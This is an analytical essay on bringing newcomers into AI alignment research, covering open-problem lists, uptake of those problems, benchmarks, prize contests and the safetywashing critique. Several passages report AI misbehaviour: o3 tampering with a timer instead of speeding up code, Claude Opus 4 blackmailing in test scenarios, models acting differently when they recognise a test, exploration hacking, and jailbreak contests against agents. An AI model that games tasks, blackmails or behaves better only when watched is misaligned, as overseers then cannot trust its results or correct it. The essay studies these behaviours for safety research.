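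Alignment also lacks an agreed framework from which to derive problems. In mechanistic interpretability, according to Sharkey and colleagues, there is still no satisfying formal definition of a "feature", which the field's most popular tools are supposed to find. Irving describes a deeper uncertainty about which of two possible worlds we are in. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and a capable system will find any gap in its overseers' defences. In "Basinland", the task is to get training close enough to a good outcome that further training moves the system the rest of the way, and partial solutions add up. A lie detector that catches 90% of lies would be a useful component in Basinland, but in Adversaria it might do harm by creating false confidence. Nobody knows which world is real, so it is uncertain how much the worked example matters. Irving suggests favouring work that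 would help in both.

Researchers can build a framework partly by attempting concrete problems. Debate is a good example. Irving and others proposed it in 2018, and human trials had exposed its flaws by 2020. Theorists then stated one of the flaws precisely: a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, is meant to avoid this flaw.

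UK AISI then derived further problems from debate by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looking for gaps in it. The argument depends on four claims: the training taught the systems to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, behaviour stays similar after deployment, and being right most of the time is safe enough. One problem this produced was eliciting bad contexts, which gives interpretability researchers a smaller target than understanding an entire network. A team member also said the work had made them think "exploration hacking" might be a larger part of alignment than they had realised. Exploration hacking is when a model avoids trying certain behaviours in training so that training can't reinforce them.

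The reply doesn't work for every problem. A commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to succeed but thought its subproblems would be broadly useful. However, the commenter doubted that researchers could formalise the largest notions first and apply them later. The commenter's example was systematic human error, because almost every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of human judgement. The team responded by assuming only that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate procedure would check whether that many errors could reverse the result, and report uncertainty if they could. This assumption makes the problem workable, though the team concedes that it is still a big assumption about people.

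The framework also reflects the people who built it. The Alignment Project says that many of its alignment questions concern debate and scalable oversight because its teams and collaborators have worked on those subjects. If debate turns out not to work, some of the problems derived from it will lose their value.

Building a framework this way is slow. Debate took seven years to go from the first proposal to the prover-estimator version, and nobody had tested that version empirically when UK AISI wrote its agenda. People who arrive after an accident may have only months, so they would mostly have to work within whatever framework already existed, with little time to find out if it was wrong.

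## How well past lists of open problems were taken up

Alignment researchers have published lists of open problems since at least 2014, so there is some evidence about whether strangers take up the problems. That evidence is patchy because hardly anyone has tracked uptake, and the word can mean four different things.

The uptake of a list can be measured by citations, attempts, solutions, or the number of researchers it brings into the field. Citations are the easiest to count. Attempts are much harder, since someone can spend two months on a listed problem and leave no public record. Counting solutions requires someone to judge whether each problem is really solved. New researchers can be hard to attribute to a list because they may end up working on something that isn't on it. If fifty beginners each spent a month on a listed problem and learned a great deal but solved nothing, the list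 would have many attempts and perhaps some new researchers, but no solutions and few citations.

Citation counts overstate uptake. Authors often cite a famous list in their first paragraph to show that their subject matters, even when they would have done the same work without it, and critics cite it too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has thousands of citations, but that is very weak evidence of how many people started a project because of it.

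Trackers that depend on volunteers understate uptake because they omit any work that nobody reports. For example, the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records the status of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems marked open there, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant that he personally didn't know of a solution.

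### Three lists from 2014 to 2021

In December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a technical agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They asked for mathematical theory rather than experiments. Their questions included how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, how it can trust a more intelligent successor whose choices it can't predict, and how designers could build a system that lets them correct it or switch it off.

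MIRI's own staff and the regulars at its workshops did most of the work that followed. Their clearest success, *Logical Induction* (2016) by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, answered much of the first question. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who computes their trades fairly quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow to use.

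*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed the switch-off question. Suppose a robot can take an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U, which may be negative. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person decides correctly, the average is E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as for either alternative. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 5. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain of U, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. But the Berkeley group was already developing its own theory of robots that are unsure what people want, so MIRI's list deserves only part of the credit.

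The larger questions on the agenda remain open, and MIRI no longer focuses on them. It began keeping its newer research private in 2018, said in 2020 that this work had largely failed, and turned to policy and public communication in 2024. Some of the theoretical work continues elsewhere. Andrew Critch proved in 2016 that two FairBots with limited proof searches will cooperate if their limits are large enough. In 2026, Levine's survey still listed how large those limits must be as an open question for mathematicians.

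*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reached far more people. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it in 2016 for machine-learning researchers, using ideas their readers already knew. The paper also suggested experiments. One, on negative side effects, put an agent in a toy world where it has to move a block past many vases, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told.

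Researchers at DeepMind soon built small grid worlds of this kind. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase can never return to a world with the vase intact, so it is penalised. The penalty worked in small grids, but the general problem remains unsolved because nobody can list the situations that a modern AI agent with internet access might make harder to reach.

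The most consequential work was on scalable oversight. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the system. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. The method doesn't help with work that people can't judge, so scalable oversight remains an open problem. Christiano and Amodei had also co-written the 2016 list, so this is a poor example of other people taking up a listed problem.

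Reward hacking has become more pressing since 2016. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, had tampered with the timer instead. The remaining two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, have grown into busy research areas, but machine learning researchers were already studying both before the list appeared. Researchers have not solved any of the five problems in the ten years since.

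Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe raised a different complaint in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020). They compared the list's vocabulary with real incidents and found that it covered a range of failures, but that a fuller account also needed to include the people and organisations around the system. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, which a researcher could call distributional shift. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Neither of these fits well under any of the five problems. If Raji and Dobbe are right, high uptake can do some harm, because newcomers who learn from a popular list may overlook the failures it leaves out.

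The third list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), was also for academics. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the systems around a model, such as defences against hackers. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that much of this audience wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers many of the same areas and includes that discussion.

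It also recorded who was working on what in 2022. Only a handful of people were working on "power-averseness", which means training models not to gain more power than a task needs, and another handful on moral decision-making. The entry for current research on using AI to do moral philosophy was "Nothing." Honesty was also a new area, but Hendrycks and his co-author expected it to become less neglected soon because it would be easy to interest machine-learning researchers in it.

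The list's assessment of honesty research proved right. By 2025 the area had enough work for Richard Ren and colleagues to publish a large test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, which found that larger models knew more but weren't more honest. Automated moral philosophy has attracted far less work. Both problems came from the same list and the same authors, so the difference was probably in how well each suited existing methods. The post also reports a concern that newcomers weak in ethics might produce poor but influential work on moral decision-making.

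Robustness research was already popular in 2021, but the problem is still unsolved. In October 2025 Carlini and others tested twelve recently published defences against attacks on language models and broke all twelve, most with a success rate above 90%.

### The 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability

The best-documented list, and the closest to shovel-ready research, is *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published in December 2022. Nanda wrote mainly for people new to the field and chose problems he thought they could most easily make progress on. He left out many directions he considered important but less concrete. For each category of problems, he gave reasons to care about it, practical advice and suggested reading.

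Nanda also estimated each problem's difficulty and how long it would take, which most lists leave out. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a B problem at least several weeks. A C problem is harder or fuzzier and might fill a two- or three-month internship. A D problem is only a rough idea, and whoever takes it on has to plan the project first. He called these estimates very rough guesses.

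Jay Bailey turned the problems into a public tracker and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* (2023). He wanted people to find problems quickly, avoid duplicating work and meet collaborators. The tracker has one column for existing work, such as posts and papers, and another for work in progress. To add an entry, people must leave a comment for the maintainer to approve.

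The tracker listed existing work on 12 of the 200 problems on 20 July 2023 and on 29 (14.5%) by 1 January 2025, according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. It added 12 problems in the list's first seven months and 17 in the next seventeen, so new entries arrived more slowly as the list aged.

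The 14.5% is based on the round "200" in the title, but the Coda version of the tracker, a second copy with filters, lists 339 numbered problems. Twenty-nine is 8.6% of those. However, many of the 339 are steps in a larger project, and several just apply a model-comparison tool that an earlier problem asks someone to build. A fair figure is probably between 9% and 15%.

Having existing work is also a much weaker standard than being solved. The tracker, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, listed existing work for 18 of its first 98 problems in May 2025, and two more entries were ambiguous. Five of the 18 are openly tentative. For example, one contributor believed that a project was a "partial solution", and another thought that a paper "may tackle" the problem. A single explanation of how a small model does addition counts towards two problems. Only five entries link to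 research papers. The rest link to posts, notebooks, code and shared documents.

But the tracker misses work that clearly belongs in it. One problem is to find out what "negative name mover" heads do outside the task in which researchers first found them. These are parts of GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to give the right name when it completes a sentence. In October 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues, including Nanda, published a detailed answer for one of these heads. They found that when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head often lowers that word's probability. The tracker still had nothing under that problem in May 2025, so even a list's author can't be relied on to update it.

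For eight more of the first 98 problems, someone had announced that they were working on the problem or wanted to, but there was no finished work. Five of those announcements were at least a year old, and the people who made them may have given up or may have finished without reporting it. Including these eight and the two ambiguous entries, 28 of the 98 problems show some sign of activity.

### Which problems people chose

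The first 98 problems cover three whole categories and the start of a fourth. Each cell below shows how many problems have existing work, out of the total for that cell.

| Category | Grade A | Grade B | Harder or mixed grades | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | none listed | 0 of 16 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 23 |
| Circuits in real language models | 2 of 3 | 2 of 17 | 2 of 18 | 6 of 38 |
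| Small models trained on algorithms | 4 of 9 | 5 of 11 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 33 |
| Superposition (first four problems) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 7 of 13 | 8 of 46 | 3 of 39 | 18 of 98 |

People preferred easy problems. Just over half of the A problems have existing work, compared with 17% of the B problems and 11% (2 of 18) of those graded plain C.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain which problems people took up. Among the B problems, they took up 5 of the 11 about algorithms, 2 of the 17 about real language models and none of the 16 about toy language models. The numbers are small, but the gap between algorithms and toy language models is hard to attribute to chance.

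The wording of the problems may explain part of it. An algorithm problem involves one task, such as sorting a list or adding five-digit numbers. The newcomer trains a small model to do the task, then works out how the model does it. Nanda had also published a full worked example on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Many of the toy-model problems involve looking for something interesting or describing how two models differ, with no stated end point. Several also lack a definition of what would count as a result.

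People largely chose the algorithm problems, which supports the streetlighting complaint. Nanda had recommended these as practice, writing that they were cleaner and should be much easier, but also less useful. He thought that toy language models could teach the field something about real ones, and noted that, to his knowledge, nobody had reverse-engineered a neuron even in a one-layer model.

A problem's position in the list may matter too. If 18 of the 29 are among the first 98, only about 11 are among the other 241. The Coda version grades 46 of those 241 as A, meaning easy. Even if all 11 were A problems, they would make up less than a quarter of the 46, compared with more than half of the easy problems near the top. Some readers presumably stopped before reaching the later problems. But 25 of the 46 are in the last category, where a typical task is to explore random neurons, and people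 may have done several of those in an afternoon without thinking them worth reporting.

That kind of work could still have been useful as training. A commenter in an online discussion said that people very often took their projects from Nanda's list and that these projects were often meant to build skill. The commenter compared this with the established sciences, where students spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. Entries in the tracker fit this description, including a hackathon project, what looks like an undergraduate's final project, an exercise for an AI safety course and a plan for a bachelor's thesis.

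Nanda would count these as successes, since he told readers that gaining skills from a project that flopped was "still a big win". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its interpretability team's own project ideas in 2024. It said that earlier lists such as Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field, although it thought his was out of date by then. Nanda stopped recommending his list in July of that year.

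This is testimony from people who liked the list, with no count to support it. Nobody seems to have checked how many of those who signed the tracker became researchers. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability drew on about 30 researchers from 18 organisations. The field had certainly grown by then, but some of these researchers had been working in it long before Nanda's list appeared. Bailey's spreadsheet contains dozens of names and email addresses, and spending a few hours writing to those people would probably tell us more about the list's effect than all the citations combined.

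### How mathematicians keep score

Mathematics has better records, because a proof usually settles whether somebody has solved a problem. David Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900. Max Dehn solved the third that year. The tenth was to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. The eighth includes the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. Even Hilbert's list has entries that nobody can mark as solved or unsolved. The sixth is to set out the axioms of physics, and the last is a general call for further work on the calculus of variations.

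Bloom's Erdős site is roughly the mathematical counterpart of Bailey's spreadsheet for interpretability. By early 2026 it listed more than 1,100 problems, about two-fifths of them solved. That share is much higher than for Nanda's problems, but Erdős posed most of his problems decades ago, to professional mathematicians who already knew how to work on them. Nanda's had been out for two years, and many of the people trying them were still learning the basics.

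Famous lists are also a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study of how long people took to settle conjectures that are still remembered, notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that the hardest ones may also be better known. The four alignment lists here are likewise the ones people still talk about, and a typical list of research ideas has probably had less uptake than any of them.

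Keeping reliable records costs money. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a set of unsolved mathematical problems for testing AI systems, each with a computer program that checks proposed solutions. The main cost is the mathematicians' time, because the problems and programs take so much work to write. In September 2026, Epoch had to change its rules for recording problems that a person and an AI system solve together, even though the checking is automatic. Alignment problems are much harder to check. No program can confirm that someone has correctly explained how a language model chooses its pronouns, so a tracker for alignment would have to pay somebody to read the work and decide.

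### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Some of the work in Nanda's tracker almost certainly didn't depend on his list. One entry, on how language models recall facts, links to a paper that Mor Geva and colleagues released in April 2023, less than four months after the list. Since 2020, Geva had been publishing on how the same parts of these models store information. Another problem on the list was whether GPT-3 could spot the pattern in the texts that most strongly activate a neuron. In May 2023, OpenAI did this with GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a project almost certainly too large to have been planned and finished in five months because of one line on the list.

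The work on negative name movers is a different case, because Nanda helped write the paper. He listed the question because he found it interesting, and he presumably worked on it for the same reason. MIRI's own researchers solved MIRI's problem, and *Concrete Problems* had two authors who helped develop the method of learning from human comparisons. For all of these lists, the strongest results often came from the people who wrote the list or from their close colleagues. A list can therefore look influential when it partly describes work its authors were about to do anyway.

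The case that these lists have a real effect is stronger for beginners. A student who needs a thesis topic and signs up for a numbered problem probably chose it because it was on the list. Without the list, the student would most likely have written a thesis on something else, perhaps after several more weeks of looking. So the benefit may be mainly time saved and a somewhat better choice of project.

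That would still be worth having in an influx. In the earlier calculation, a list that only saved each supervised newcomer one month would raise the unprepared field's total from 540 useful months to 630. People arriving after an accident might also depend on a list more than Nanda's readers did, because fewer experienced researchers per newcomer would be available to suggest projects. But past lists give little reason to expect that publishing the hardest problems would be enough to get strangers to solve them.

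A future author could measure the effect of publishing problems directly by writing a set of them, publishing a random half, and paying someone a year later to search for work on all of them. The unpublished half would show how much work would have happened anyway. The comparison would slightly understate the effect if reading the published problems led people to think of some of the unpublished ones. If 15% of the published problems and 5% of the unpublished ones attracted work, the author would need about 140 problems in each half for a good chance of detecting the difference, so a list as long as Nanda's, which had 339 problems, would be enough.

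## Benchmarks and prize competitions as entry points

Benchmarks and prize competitions could give newcomers useful work when nobody is free to supervise them. A newcomer who picks a problem from a list still has to decide what to try and how to tell whether they have succeeded. A benchmark has a scoring rule that defines success. A prize competition leaves more for them to decide, but it offers a deadline, some money and a promise that somebody will read the work.

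### How a benchmark replaces some supervision

Suppose a benchmark contains 500 disguised harmful requests, all of which a model should refuse. A newcomer runs a standard model on the requests and gets a score of 62%. If the published score for that model is also about 62%, their set-up works. They can then change the model's training data, run the test again, and know the same day whether the change helped, without anyone telling them what to measure or interpreting the results for them. A public table of scores also shows them which methods have worked and what score a new one has to beat.

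Public comparison is most useful when entrants share their methods. In 2026, ARC Prize, which runs contests on reasoning puzzles rather than safety, added mid-competition awards for the best open-source entries. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) links to the first winner's code and write-up, so anyone who joined afterwards could start from the leading entry.

Scored tasks could therefore occupy the newcomers who, by the earlier calculation, would have no supervisor. Writing a benchmark also takes about the same effort whether ten people use it or ten thousand.

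All of this assumes that the score rises only when models get safer. This requires that models can't score well without the safety property, and that general capability gains alone don't raise the score. Scores must also have room to improve, and models must behave in the test as they would in use. Each of these conditions has failed in practice.

### Gridworlds and Safety Gym

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. It contains eight kinds of small grid world, each built around a safety problem, several of them from the 2016 list. In one world, an agent earns reward for watering tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. The agent sees only the reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score for how many tomatoes it actually watered. An agent that takes the shortcut gets a high reward but a low hidden score. The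 hidden score was a good idea, but the worlds were so simple that a programmer could pass any of them with a hand-written rule.

OpenAI's Safety Gym followed in 2019. Simulated robots had to reach goals or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and a separate "cost" counted their mistakes. Researchers compared algorithms by how much reward they earned while keeping the cost under a limit. This suited people who already worked on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and many of them used it. But Safety Gym defines the cost in advance, so a newcomer could do competent work on it for years without having to work out how to define one. Nobody knows how to do that for a language model that advises people or writes software.

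### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

When a problem has no scoring rule, people have to judge the entries. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-researcher non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as, roughly, making models answer honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

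ARC's example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when a thief fools the camera, which is when an honest answer matters. Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the translator, and ARC looked for a case in which it would produce the simulator instead. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it handled all the counterexamples listed so far.

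The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed using continuity by penalising sudden switches in a reporter's answers during training. A thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change between the last two attempts, because almost the same thing happened in both, but the simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores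 its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what that state describes, so the translator would switch suddenly too.

ARC found several new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples among the entries. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. It sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described how each family could fail. Ten times as many entrants would probably have produced mostly repeats. The published counterexamples, which are close to the record of dead ends that Riggs wanted, should help later researchers avoid repeating these approaches.

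The contest looks better as a way into the field. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He didn't think his ideas were substantive progress on alignment, but he had learned the problem well enough to criticise ARC's account of it. Marks was then a doctoral student in mathematics and later co-wrote one of the papers on linear probes that UK AISI recommends. However, ARC also credited people who already worked in alignment, such as Victoria Krakovna and Abram Demski, and its results don't show how many entrants stayed in the field.

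Judging limits how far such a contest can grow. ARC said it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. An expert who needs two hours per proposal would take about ten working weeks to judge 197 proposals and roughly two years to judge 2,000.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, another 2022 contest, automated much of its judging. It asked for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Each entry included at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organisers also ran entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by exploiting quirks of GPT-3 (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). They had people check samples of the winning tasks, because a task with the right and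 wrong answers swapped would also make larger models look worse.

One winning task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions. For example, it asked models to complete "a beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guessed at random, but many larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they answered as if the "not" weren't there.

The contest drew 50 submissions in its first round and 49 in its second, some of them revised entries from the first. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, so the organisers paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. No entry met the criteria for the five $20,000 second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. Many of the tasks showed the effect without strong evidence that it would matter in the real world.

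Many of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022) tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made performance on those four level off or turn upwards.

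Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. They warn that the tasks weren't solved, since the largest PaLM was often no better than the smallest and had only just begun to recover on the "not" questions. But McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse as it grew.

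The prize was a cheap way to find odd behaviour that experts might have missed, but it was less reliable for deciding what to fix. Someone who spent 2023 repairing one of these failures could easily have found that the next generation of models didn't have it.

### The safetywashing objection

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that the same thing can happen with many safety benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

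The team first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and used the weighted combination along which the models differed most as the score. That combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 100% if the rankings match, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if they are reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team treated correlations below 40% as low.

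| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
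| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks had high correlations. One of them was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the study, had helped create.

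If models that know more and reason better score higher on TruthfulQA, the next model will probably score higher even if its developer does no work on truthfulness. A newcomer's method might add three points while a new model adds ten. The public leaderboard would then mostly show who had the best model, and a model released a year later might have gained the same three points without the newcomer's method.

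Calibration shows how a scoring rule can cause this. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, where lower is better, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident but right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet its score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10, which looks much better because lower scores are better. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the calibration part, the correlation was 20.1%.

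A correlation across existing models doesn't prove that capability causes the higher scores, because the most capable models may also come from developers who do more safety training. Safety training can't fully explain the correlation, though, since TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among "base" models, which hadn't yet been trained as chatbots. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since two rankings can match perfectly while the scores hardly differ.

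The objection is weaker when everyone has to use the same model. For example, the 88.8% correlation between capability and accuracy on QuALITY doesn't show whether debate helped the judges in the experiments described earlier. Ren and colleagues reply that rules such as holding the model fixed have historically been weak, because later researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer to build the control into the score. The large honesty test that Ren led in 2025 does this by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs rather than with the truth.

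*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends working on "safety problems that aren't solved with scale". This is sensible advice for an influx of researchers, but it is hard to follow because the relationship between a benchmark and capability can change. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it, and McKenzie and colleagues listed it as an example of inverse scaling. A year later, its correlation with capability was above 80%. Similarly, sycophancy got worse with capability in 2024, but it may not in 2027.

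### What later audits found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the objection. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other benchmarks in their own category, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result developers report for a new model, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. Ren's team had judged bias benchmarks generally free of this problem, but had warned about the BBQ questions whose text gives the answer.

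How a benchmark is scored also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to produce similar rankings if both used a language model as judge than if both covered the same subject. A newcomer who raises a score on such a benchmark may partly have learned what language-model judges rate highly.

Tests of models acting as agents, using tools over several steps, give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the LMArena leaderboard, a popular measure of general ability. The line between ability and alignment benchmarks is unsettled, however, since Ren's team had counted an earlier version of the leaderboard as an alignment benchmark.

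*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. Models' knowledge and reasoning had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Adding newer models weakened the second correlation to −0.16, with wide uncertainty. Small samples can mislead badly here. Two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across eighteen.

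The audit also found that a useless model could outscore some real ones on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of those two rates, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. On another of the tests, AgentHarm, an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the highest safety score there, which may have been partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

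Competitions with live attackers avoid some of these weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 worked, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Attacking a model takes persistence and imagination more than a research background, so a contest like this could occupy thousands of newcomers at once, though it would help much more with finding vulnerabilities than with fixing them.

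### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

A benchmark stops being useful when most good models get nearly the same score. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one. In Wang and colleagues' audit, half of the 22 models refused every request in a jailbreak test that used a single role-play prompt. Averaging over three prompts left no model with a perfect score. Harder prompts can make a test useful again, but somebody has to keep writing them, and a perfect score may only mean that the attacks are old. Most of the twelve defences that Carlini and others broke in 2025 had looked strong against earlier attacks.

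Models that can tell they are being tested are harder to deal with. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real conversations, and measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

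Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran the original versions of the blackmail scenarios in 2025. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that the scenario was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference. OpenAI and Apollo Research found stronger evidence that year by editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove the idea that it was being tested. The model misbehaved less when its reasoning included that idea.

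A public leaderboard could make this worse. If a training method makes models better at recognising the benchmark, their scores rise and the method spreads, even though the models are no safer in use. Organisers can keep some tests private, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with its models, but they have to run the entries themselves. This slows feedback to newcomers and takes up more of the staff time the benchmark was meant to save.

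### Which questions suit which format

Benchmarks suit questions where people agree on what success looks like and can check it much faster than they can achieve it. The lie-detector experiment described earlier would work well. If everyone has to use the same four models, a more capable model released next year can't raise anyone's score, and the limit on false alarms rules out a detector that flags everything. Jailbreak resistance would also work if the attacks keep changing. Refusal needs a matching test of harmless requests, because a score for refusal alone would reward a model that refused every request. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

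Checking the benchmarks would be a good first project. Desai's team released its scores and model outputs, so a newcomer could run a new safety test on some of the same models and see whether the test mostly measures reasoning. The five people who audited the agent-safety tests were all independent researchers, so this work doesn't require a job at an AI company.

A prize for ideas works better than a benchmark when an expert can recognise a good answer, or find the flaw in a bad one, but can't write a program that does the same. ELK was a good fit because one counterexample could defeat a whole family of proposals. The open question about how far two FairBots must search would fit even better, since logicians can check a proof without agreeing on how much the result matters for safety. Prizes also suit searches for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Organisers should expect many similar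 entries and budget for judges before they announce the prize money.

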